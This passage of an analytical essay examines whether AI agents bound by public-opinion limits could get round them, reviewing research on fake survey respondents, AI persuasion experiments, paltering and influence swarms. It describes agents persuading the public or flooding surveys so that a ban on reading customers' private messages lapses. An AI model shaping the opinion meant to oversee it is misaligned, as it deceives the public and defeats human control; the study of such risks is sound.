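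These results assume that the error is independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and there the average true value falls without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if value and error are both normally distributed and value varies more than error, stricter selection keeps raising the true value even when the two are correlated. They call this effect benign because the score becomes less informative among the top options but still leads to good ones. In their other example, large errors go with low true values, and selection drives the true value down to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's heavy tail is somewhat thinner, so the thickness of the tail alone is not enough to judge the danger.

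A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is closer to the case of changing opinions. A recommender adjusts what it shows according to a user's requests, and the user's taste drifts towards what the recommender has already shown. The test for choosing a recommender underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the true score. Yet the setting with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. The formula gives near-perfect matches enormous scores, which makes extreme results likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the example as compelling evidence about real systems.

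To apply the theory to an opinion limit, one can treat each act the agents might perform as an option. Low measured opposition is then a high score, and the true value is how acceptable the act would be on full consideration, or how little harm it does. Measured opposition always lies between 0 and 100%, so it can't have a power-law tail, but harm can have one if a few acts do far more damage than the rest. The error is very large for a disastrous act that few people oppose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss the same possibility for algorithms that do well in tests and badly once released. They call this discussion speculative because value and error depend on each other in such cases, so their theorems do not apply.

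The strong effect also requires strict selection, whereas an agent under a limit only has to get opposition below 50%. A single agent with one act in mind exerts little selection pressure, but agents that check thousands of acts against the limit and perform whichever pass exert much more.

It also matters whether the largest errors go with the worst acts. Reading private messages is most profitable with the customers the agents can overcharge the most, so the agents have the strongest reason to soften opposition where the harm is greatest. If that is generally true, an opinion limit resembles Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example. They call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Without such a study of public opinion, we know from the theory that a strong effect is possible, but not how likely it is.

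### Fake respondents and fake crowds

An agent can also distort the measurement of public opinion without changing anyone's opinion. One way is to use synthetic respondents, which are programs that answer surveys or comment in public as if they were people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built with OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each survey, it took on a random age, income, education and home state. It stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, and imitated human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors. In 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch bots and inattentive people, it failed ten times. When a question asked for something few people could do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, it almost always declined.

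Westwood then added a short instruction to favour one party. The Republican share of the model's votes for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3% when it was told to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when it was told to favour Democrats, while the party affiliations it reported barely changed. He also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each.

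Those polls were nearly tied. An attack on an opinion limit needs many more fake respondents if opposition is well above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and real opposition is 58%. To bring the survey result below the threshold, 138 of the 1,000 respondents would have to be fakes who never object. If real opposition were 52%, 39 would be enough.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that getting AI programs into a survey is harder than having them complete it. Established survey companies keep a history of each account and look for suspicious patterns across devices and surveys, and Westwood did not test his program against such a system. He also withheld his code. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents.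 Westwood thinks surveys that draw people at random from addresses or telephone numbers are probably immune.

Estimates of how many agents are answering surveys differ widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on the other platforms, and most of these agents looked more like older scripted bots than language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their detector had identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test and flagged none of the 124 human ones. But Prolific made the detector and paid for the study, and Westwood points out that outsiders cannot check it.

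*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% to 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two teams used different tests, and Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Neither result shows that anyone coordinated the fake respondents to favour one answer. If 1% of a sample were fakes who all accepted message reading, measured opposition would fall only from 58% to 57.4%. If 16% were, it would fall to 48.7%, and the limit would lapse.

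Survey companies can catch more agents by combining checks. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each take a survey 40 times. No single check caught them all. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two commercial agents on every run, and logging paste attempts caught two others every time. The remaining five, which all used the same free browser tool, always followed an instruction hidden in the page. Together, these three checks would have caught all 360 runs.

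That result would probably not last, because nobody had tuned the agents to avoid the checks. A check for whether a respondent is human is itself a measure, and people who build synthetic respondents will optimise against it. Checks can also flag real people. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, although some of them were probably using AI. Rilla and colleagues found that free-text answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use also leaves patterns across a respondent's full set of answers.

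Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker. Three of Rilla's agents ran on a single computer for the price of electricity, and the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. At that price, the 138 fakes in the earlier calculation would cost about $250, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested the commercial agents Gemini, Claude and Perplexity and found that they sometimes declined to take part on ethical grounds, but an attacker could choose an agent that does not refuse.

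Real respondents also use AI. Westwood cites a Prolific sample from 2024 in which 34.3% said they had used it to answer open-ended questions. These people belong in the survey, but if they ask a chatbot what to write about message reading, the chatbot may supply the opinion as well as the words.

Public comments are easier to flood than surveys, because anyone can submit them and nobody draws a sample. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 net neutrality decision were fake. Language models make such comments harder to detect, because they can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the early model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them to a federal website. They made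 up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and people who later tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance.

Fake crowds can change real opinions too. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas that join online communities, test messages there and keep the ones that work. Detectors usually look for accounts that behave too much alike, so personas with different voices and posting habits are harder to find. People who meet the same view from many seemingly independent strangers may assume that most people hold it and move towards it. If they do, a survey that excludes every fake respondent will accurately record an opinion that the fake crowd produced.

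Schroeder and colleagues give a warning and propose policies, but they report no detection rates of their own. Earlier campaigns also provide little evidence of large effects. Russia's Twitter operation in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to blunt messages, slow testing and the cost of human labour, all of which language models could change.

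### Whether opinion is worse than other measures

Every regulator relies on measures that someone can game, which is a good objection to singling out opinion when the concern is a corrupted count. Companies have cheated on emissions tests, and survey fraud is older than language models. Other measures can also be accurate and still mislead, as in the example of the drilled pupils.

An agent can shift public opinion unusually easily without changing its own conduct. A factory with an accurate meter on its chimney has to emit less to get a lower reading, but an agent can lower opposition by talking to people, which many agents already do all day. The public is also less likely to correct the problem. When a school drills its pupils for a test, parents can notice and demand a better test. People won over by a misleading campaign see nothing wrong with the practice it promoted, so they have no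 reason to ask for a better limit on it.

Opinion can also pick up harms that nobody thought to list, which other measures can't. If a rule banned only specified injuries, agents could look for a profitable one it left out. This is a reason to keep measuring opinion while adding other measures. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal so that their errors partly cancel, which works only if the errors are largely independent. Averaging the 20 survey designs would give a figure close to 58% again. But if the agents had already persuaded the public, all 20 would be too low, and a regulator would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of what customers paid.

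## Experiments on how far AI conversation changes attitudes

In the example of private messages, the ban lapsed once opposition among people who knew of the practice fell from 65% to 54%. Those figures were invented, but researchers have measured how much a conversation with a chatbot changes real people's attitudes, mostly on ordinary political questions. They studied persuasion, which means changing someone's attitude by giving reasons or evidence that the person can inspect. But people could inspect much less of what the chatbots told them than this definition suggests.

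### What a shift of ten points means

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. A participant reads a statement, such as a policy proposal, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100, often by answering three similar questions whose average becomes the score. The participant then exchanges a few messages with a language model that has instructions to argue for the statement, and rates it again. A control group, chosen at random, usually talks with a model about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is

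effect = average final score of the persuaded group − average final score of the control group.

These experiments use a control group because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and those who start near one end of the scale tend to drift towards the middle. Both groups drift in the same way, so subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes the drift.

An effect of 10 means that people end up an average of ten points higher on the scale, not that ten people in a hundred changed sides, although the papers often call the unit a percentage point. The difference matters because an opinion limit depends on how many people hold a view. Suppose 58 people out of 100 oppose message reading (they rate it below 50), and average support then rises by ten points. If all 58 started at 20 and everyone moved up by ten, opposition would still be 58%. If 20 of the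 58 had started at 45 instead, those 20 would cross the midpoint and opposition would fall to 38%. If twelve opponents went from 10 to 93 and nobody else moved, opposition would be 46%. A regulator could not tell from the average alone whether the limit would hold.

### Training and prompting against size and targeting

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) mainly sought to find out what makes a language model more persuasive. They collected 76,977 completed responses from UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved people by 9.4 points.

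| What changed | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.4 |

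The newer GPT-4o's gain in persuasiveness came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text. OpenAI does not publish what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which step produced the gain.

Others can copy the method in the third row. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small open model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method selects single replies, whereas Krueger's outer loop selected whole agents by their results. A developer could use it to select replies by their predicted effect on opposition to its own agent.

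The small gain from tailoring is consistent with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That study also found no clear gain from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

An agent could still gain by choosing whom to talk to. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, Hackenburg's team estimated an effect of 15.9 points across all participants and 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. People who disagree can shift further, and their answers are the ones that count against an agent under an opinion limit.

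Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the greater persuasion, since telling one model to make information up made its claims slightly less accurate but did not increase its effect. Instead, models that produced more claims also made more mistakes.

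Elections differ because many voters have already picked a side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, December 2025). In all three countries, a brief chat moved people towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Facts and evidence, for instance about policy, persuaded more than arguments about personality, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, and models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that such errors can spread even when the models have explicit instructions to stay truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how the result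 carries over to a campaign, where voters might not know this or might not listen.

### Experts against AI

It is hard to judge a ten-point effect without knowing how far a skilled person could shift attitudes in the same kind of chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

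| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's.

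The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54.

This study also counted people who changed sides, which is closer to what an opinion limit measures. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. If all of the 58% who oppose message reading had such a conversation and 48% of them changed sides, opposition would fall to about 30%, assuming no supporters moved the other way. Persuasion probably accounts for less than the full 48%, since some people near the midpoint would have crossed it anyway. It is also unclear how many people would sit through such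 a conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to a control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, but participants were giving up real money, so the result is hard to explain as polite answers on a questionnaire.

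*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether a model could get people to sign real UK petitions, and found sizeable effects. But Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing that work, note that fact-heavy conversations, which shift attitudes most, did less to produce political action. The arguments that influence a limit on AI based on complaints or petitions might therefore differ from those that influence one based on a survey.

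There are reasons to expect AI to be less persuasive outside these experiments. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and a friend or a doctor may have influence that a stranger lacks. The human persuaders had to type and could not copy and paste, whereas canvassers normally work by voice and face to face. The participants were paid, so they had already agreed to listen.

### How long the change lasts

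An effect measured a minute after a conversation may not last. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The follow-up to the expert study came after five to ten months, usually ten. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

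The two follow-ups used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into a single decay curve. Still, if the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months, but 14% was. Most of the effect probably fades early, while a small part lasts much longer.

The timing of the survey matters for an opinion limit. If a survey takes place every January, conversations in the few days before it would affect the result far more than those the previous March. An agent or developer that knew the date could concentrate its effort just before it. An act becomes permissible as soon as the figure falls below the threshold, so agents could continue until the next survey even if opinion returned to its old level. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but no one has tested this.

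### Persuasion by volume of information

The result with the slowed AI suggests that its advantage comes from making more checkable claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a person or a machine. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its information the most. Ratings for strong arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by six or seven.

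The 2025 study had found the same pattern. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and instructing the AI to supply facts was more persuasive than storytelling, moral appeals and the other strategies from theories of persuasion. At that rate, the full-speed AI's 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but its lead over the slowed version was only 4.2, so later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

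Neither study proves that the claims cause the change. Slowing an AI down reduces everything it writes, not just its claims, although the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did. A long list of facts might persuade because each fact persuades a little, because one of them happens to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. The last possibility is the most troubling if public opinion is meant to constrain AI, because people would be reacting to the appearance of evidence.

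Participants were poor at judging the quality of what they were told. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

An agent that argued for its own permissions would have an even greater advantage, because it would hold most of the relevant facts. If asked about reading private messages, it could state within seconds how many customers had received a lower price, how rarely an employee saw a message and how many frauds it had caught. The customer could not check these figures during the conversation, and an outsider would struggle to check them too. The researchers could check claims about housing or taxation by searching the web, but a search would turn up little about what one firm's agents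 did last month unless the firm had published it.

People who can't check a claim can still consider who is making it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's ability to correct mistaken beliefs about economics and found that it persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Customers might similarly discount an agent's argument for letting it read their messages, at least if they realise that it has something to gain. In these experiments, only the participant argued the other side. In a real public dispute, the agent would also face rival campaigners, who could use their own AI to produce counter-arguments just as quickly.

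### Whether truth protects people

If people respond to evidence, they should be harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The study had no control group without persuasion because earlier work had found almost no change in such groups.

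On average, AI was just as persuasive when it argued for a false theory as when it argued against one. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it debunked one. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, and it complied with 97% of requests to promote a theory. Participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's. Debunking had an advantage only in producing the largest changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

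This changed when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because, in 15% of the conversations meant to promote the theory, the model did not argue for it at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it had started listing facts. In the others, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by stressing the suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

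Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all allowed to invent evidence, raised belief in the theories they were asked to promote by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to invent evidence but mostly argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such requests, but the developers of the other three had not.

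Requiring agents to argue accurately would therefore help, though probably less with limits set by public opinion than with conspiracy theories. The rule made the model promoting conspiracy theories less persuasive because most of the theories were false and had little true evidence behind them. But people can approve or condemn reading private messages to set prices, and much can truthfully be said in its favour. An agent could say only that, never mention the customers who paid more, and still comply fully with the rule.

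In the same experiments, after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, from a system that could identify the false claims. To correct paltering, someone would have to supply what the agent left out, and possibly only the agent's developer has that information.

In the last of the four experiments, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most about 9 points, even with models that had strongly shifted private belief. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, perhaps because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, persuasion may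 shift responses to an anonymous survey more easily than signed public comments, even though public comments are easier to flood with fakes.

### Warnings

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice before a conversation with an AI. It warned that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no clear difference, and general trust in AI did not measurably fall.

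The warning reduced persuasion by a modest 1.8 points in an experiment on housing policy and by a little over 3 points in one on 15 political topics, where the evidence was borderline. In both, the model usually argued against the participant's initial view, so some of the change in the unwarned group may have been ordinary drift towards the middle. If so, the warning removed more than half of the real persuasion. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

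In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 UK adults. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, on issues where people's views had proved easy to change before. Without any notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points over the conversation. With a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and its orders to hide that aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

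The label most likely failed because it added no new information. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system but not what the system is trying to achieve.

The two studies' results are consistent if a notice works by alerting people that the AI may be trying to persuade them. Even so, about half of the effect remained in both studies, and voters in the three-country study shifted their views even though they knew what the AI was trying to do. Notices may also become less protective as people get used to seeing them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose can be trusted only if the company that writes it is honest. Neither study tested whether a warning makes people just as resistant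 to an accurate and balanced argument.

An agent under an opinion limit would have another reason to avoid such a notice. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Requiring agents to disclose that they were trying to reduce opposition to their own conduct might therefore increase that opposition.

### When the subject is AI itself

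All of these results concern topics such as taxes, candidates and conspiracy theories. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI argued for its own permissions, against its own shutdown or about the rules that bind it, so whether the results apply to the public opinion meant to constrain AI is untested.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the closest case. In it, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, and 34 of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even without informing them, which is similar to the example of private messages. The models were told to act as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. Even so, 44% of the participants who discussed the chatbot proposals said the conversation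 had changed their views. Individual answers on these proposals moved up or down by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.9 for proposals on American politics.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, hears competing experts and discusses the same proposals in small groups. Opinion on the chatbot proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. A control group that talked with the models about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the discussion mattered, not just using a chatbot. The results are mildly reassuring because they give no sign that present models steer people towards rules that suit AI. But the models had no stake in the answers, and nobody had told them to persuade people.

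The effect could be larger or smaller if an AI agent had a stake in the outcome. In the expert study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and most people know little about what agents are permitted to do. But Costello's team found that AI was less persuasive to people who trusted AI less, and they are presumably the people most likely to oppose giving agents more freedom.

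## Whether AI persuasion can move a whole population

The people in these experiments had agreed to listen, and most of them rated the proposal again within minutes. To lift an opinion limit, agents would have to reach people who had agreed to nothing, and the change would have to last until the next survey. A rough estimate of the result needs three numbers:

fall in opposition = share of adults reached × effect among those reached × share of the effect that persists.

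Suppose agents reach 30% of adults, opposition among those adults falls by ten points, and half of that fall remains when the survey takes place. Opposition across the population then drops by

0.30 × 10 × 0.50 = 1.5 points.

In the private messages example, opposition stands at 58% and must fall by at least eight percentage points before the limit lapses. That means at least eight in every hundred people must stop opposing the practice, whereas most of the experiments measured changes in points on a scale of agreement.

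| What changes in the estimate | Reached | Effect | Persisting | Fall in opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% | 10 | 50% | 1.5 |
| The survey comes straight after the conversations | 30% | 10 | 100% | 3.0 |
| The survey comes about ten months later | 30% | 10 | 15% | 0.5 |
| Agents reach as many adults as use chatbots in the US | 49% | 10 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Agents reach every adult | 100% | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
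| Nearly half of the opponents reached change sides | 30% | 28 | 50% | 4.2 |

The 15% comes from the long follow-up to the expert study, and the 49% from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The last row uses the 48% of opponents who changed sides in the expert study, which probably overestimates the effect of persuasion alone.

No row in the table gets to eight points. If the effect is ten points and half of it fades, agents could talk to every adult in the country and shift opinion by only five points. Even with the much larger effect in the last row, they would have to talk to 57% of adults to shift it by eight.

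### Repeated contact and narrow majorities

An assistant that people use all year can return to a subject many times. Suppose each monthly conversation lowers opposition by ten points among the people it reaches, and 40% of any fall is left a month later, roughly what the one-month follow-up on GPT-4o found. The falls then accumulate towards

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

just after each conversation, and sink to 6.7 just before the next. If agents reach 49% of adults this way, opposition across the population is 8.2 points lower after each round and 3.3 points lower before the next one. The limit would lapse if the survey happened to follow a round of conversations. This is a generous estimate, since it assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first.

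Frequent contact with chatbots is also less common. According to Pew, 24% of American adults use one daily. If agents could influence only these daily users, opposition among them would have to fall by 33 points, from 58% to 25%, to lower national opposition by eight points.

Agents need to change far fewer minds when opinion is already close to the limit. With opposition at 51%, the 1.5-point fall from the first row is enough. Agents could also manage with far fewer conversations by targeting weak opponents. They matter more than undecided people because an opinion limit counts only opponents, so winning over someone with no view changes nothing unless that person was about to become an opponent. Suppose weak opponents make up 5% of adults, agents talk to all of them, half stop opposing the practice, and half of those drift back. Opposition falls by 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points, from 51%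 to 49.75%.

Opposing campaigns can offset the agents' effect. If campaigners against message reading hold equally effective conversations with 20% of adults, the fall in the first row shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5. If they reach as many people as the agents do, the fall disappears.

### Getting people to listen

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further, arguing that the effects found in studies do not carry over to the real world. Study participants volunteer for long conversations full of information, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep must first get people to listen. Tadepalli suspects that people willing to have such conversations don't hold their views very strongly.

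AI campaign texts give some idea of how large this obstacle is. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections texted voters using chatbots loaded with approved material, which could hold thousands of conversations in a day. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. With 1.7% in place of 30%, the estimated fall is less than a tenth of a point.

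His other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and more than 90% of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. An effect of one or two points could easily go undetected when the polls are off by four. The advertisements were also mostly short videos with AI-generated pictures, so their failure shows little about whether a chatbot that answers voters' questions can persuade them. One showed a Trojan horse full of left-wing politicians, and a Democratic strategist told NHPR that such spots often became absurd.

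Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. In OpenAI's first report on operations that had used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and others may have gone unnoticed by both the public and investigators. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about would also use better models than those early operations did.

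Some field evidence suggests otherwise. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert test in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The model's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The same model had reached about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, where paid raters judged written arguments in the style of that forum. In the Reddit test, the model also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which an ordinary laboratory study would not have allowed.

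The Reddit users had not agreed to talk to an AI, so the test removes one of the usual doubts about experiments. Tadepalli's main objection still applies, because people on that forum ask to hear opposing arguments. Linch is closer to the sceptics. He judges that AI's skill at persuasion in the broad sense, including building relationships and moving crowds, is somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional, and he gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments.

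Cost is a smaller obstacle than attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. In a country of 100 million adults, lowering opposition by eight points means changing eight million minds, which would cost $384 million to $600 million at those prices. A fall of 1.5 points would cost $72 million to about $113 million. The true cost would probably be higher, since a campaign runs out of easily persuaded people and has to win back those who drift. But a firm could pay it if the forbidden practice were profitable enough. AI also saves only a quarter to a half of the cost of traditional campaigning, so anyone who could afford the AI campaign could nearly afford a traditional one.

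### Assistants that already have an audience

People seek out AI assistants, so an assistant can reach them without interrupting them as a campaign must. Pew found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT after it tells him that it should not try to manipulate his views. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the way a user already leans, leaving the user more confident without having learned much.

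Few people use assistants this way so far. In a Pew Research Center survey taken weeks before the midterms, 8% of adults said they were asking chatbots about the elections (*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of those, 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote. If people ask assistants about the rules for AI as rarely as they ask about elections, assistants would reach far fewer people this way than the 30% in the first estimate.

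But the comparison may understate an agent's reach. An agent that reads private messages to set prices already talks to the affected customers, who can ask it why a price has changed even if they have no interest in politics or AI policy. Tadepalli's argument does not cover such cases well. He limits it to direct communication of information and opinions, and excludes AIs that control a platform and its recommendations. His evidence also comes from senders who had to find an audience.

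Outsiders are also trying to reach the public through chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that candidates now track what chatbots say about them and try to improve it by adding material to sites the models draw on, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the election site Ballotpedia. One candidate near Denver created Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents because chatbots did not recognise that their race existed. A trade association could similarly add material about AI agents, and people would then receive its arguments from an assistant they had chosen to ask. Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes opinion.

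### The case for worrying about more powerful systems

Much of the dispute is about future systems. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI persuader would be more like a trusted adviser than a salesman. People have good reason to believe an assistant that has been right for years, and those who double-check everything it tells them will work more slowly than those who don't. A false claim would arrive among a lot of sound advice, in the same tone.

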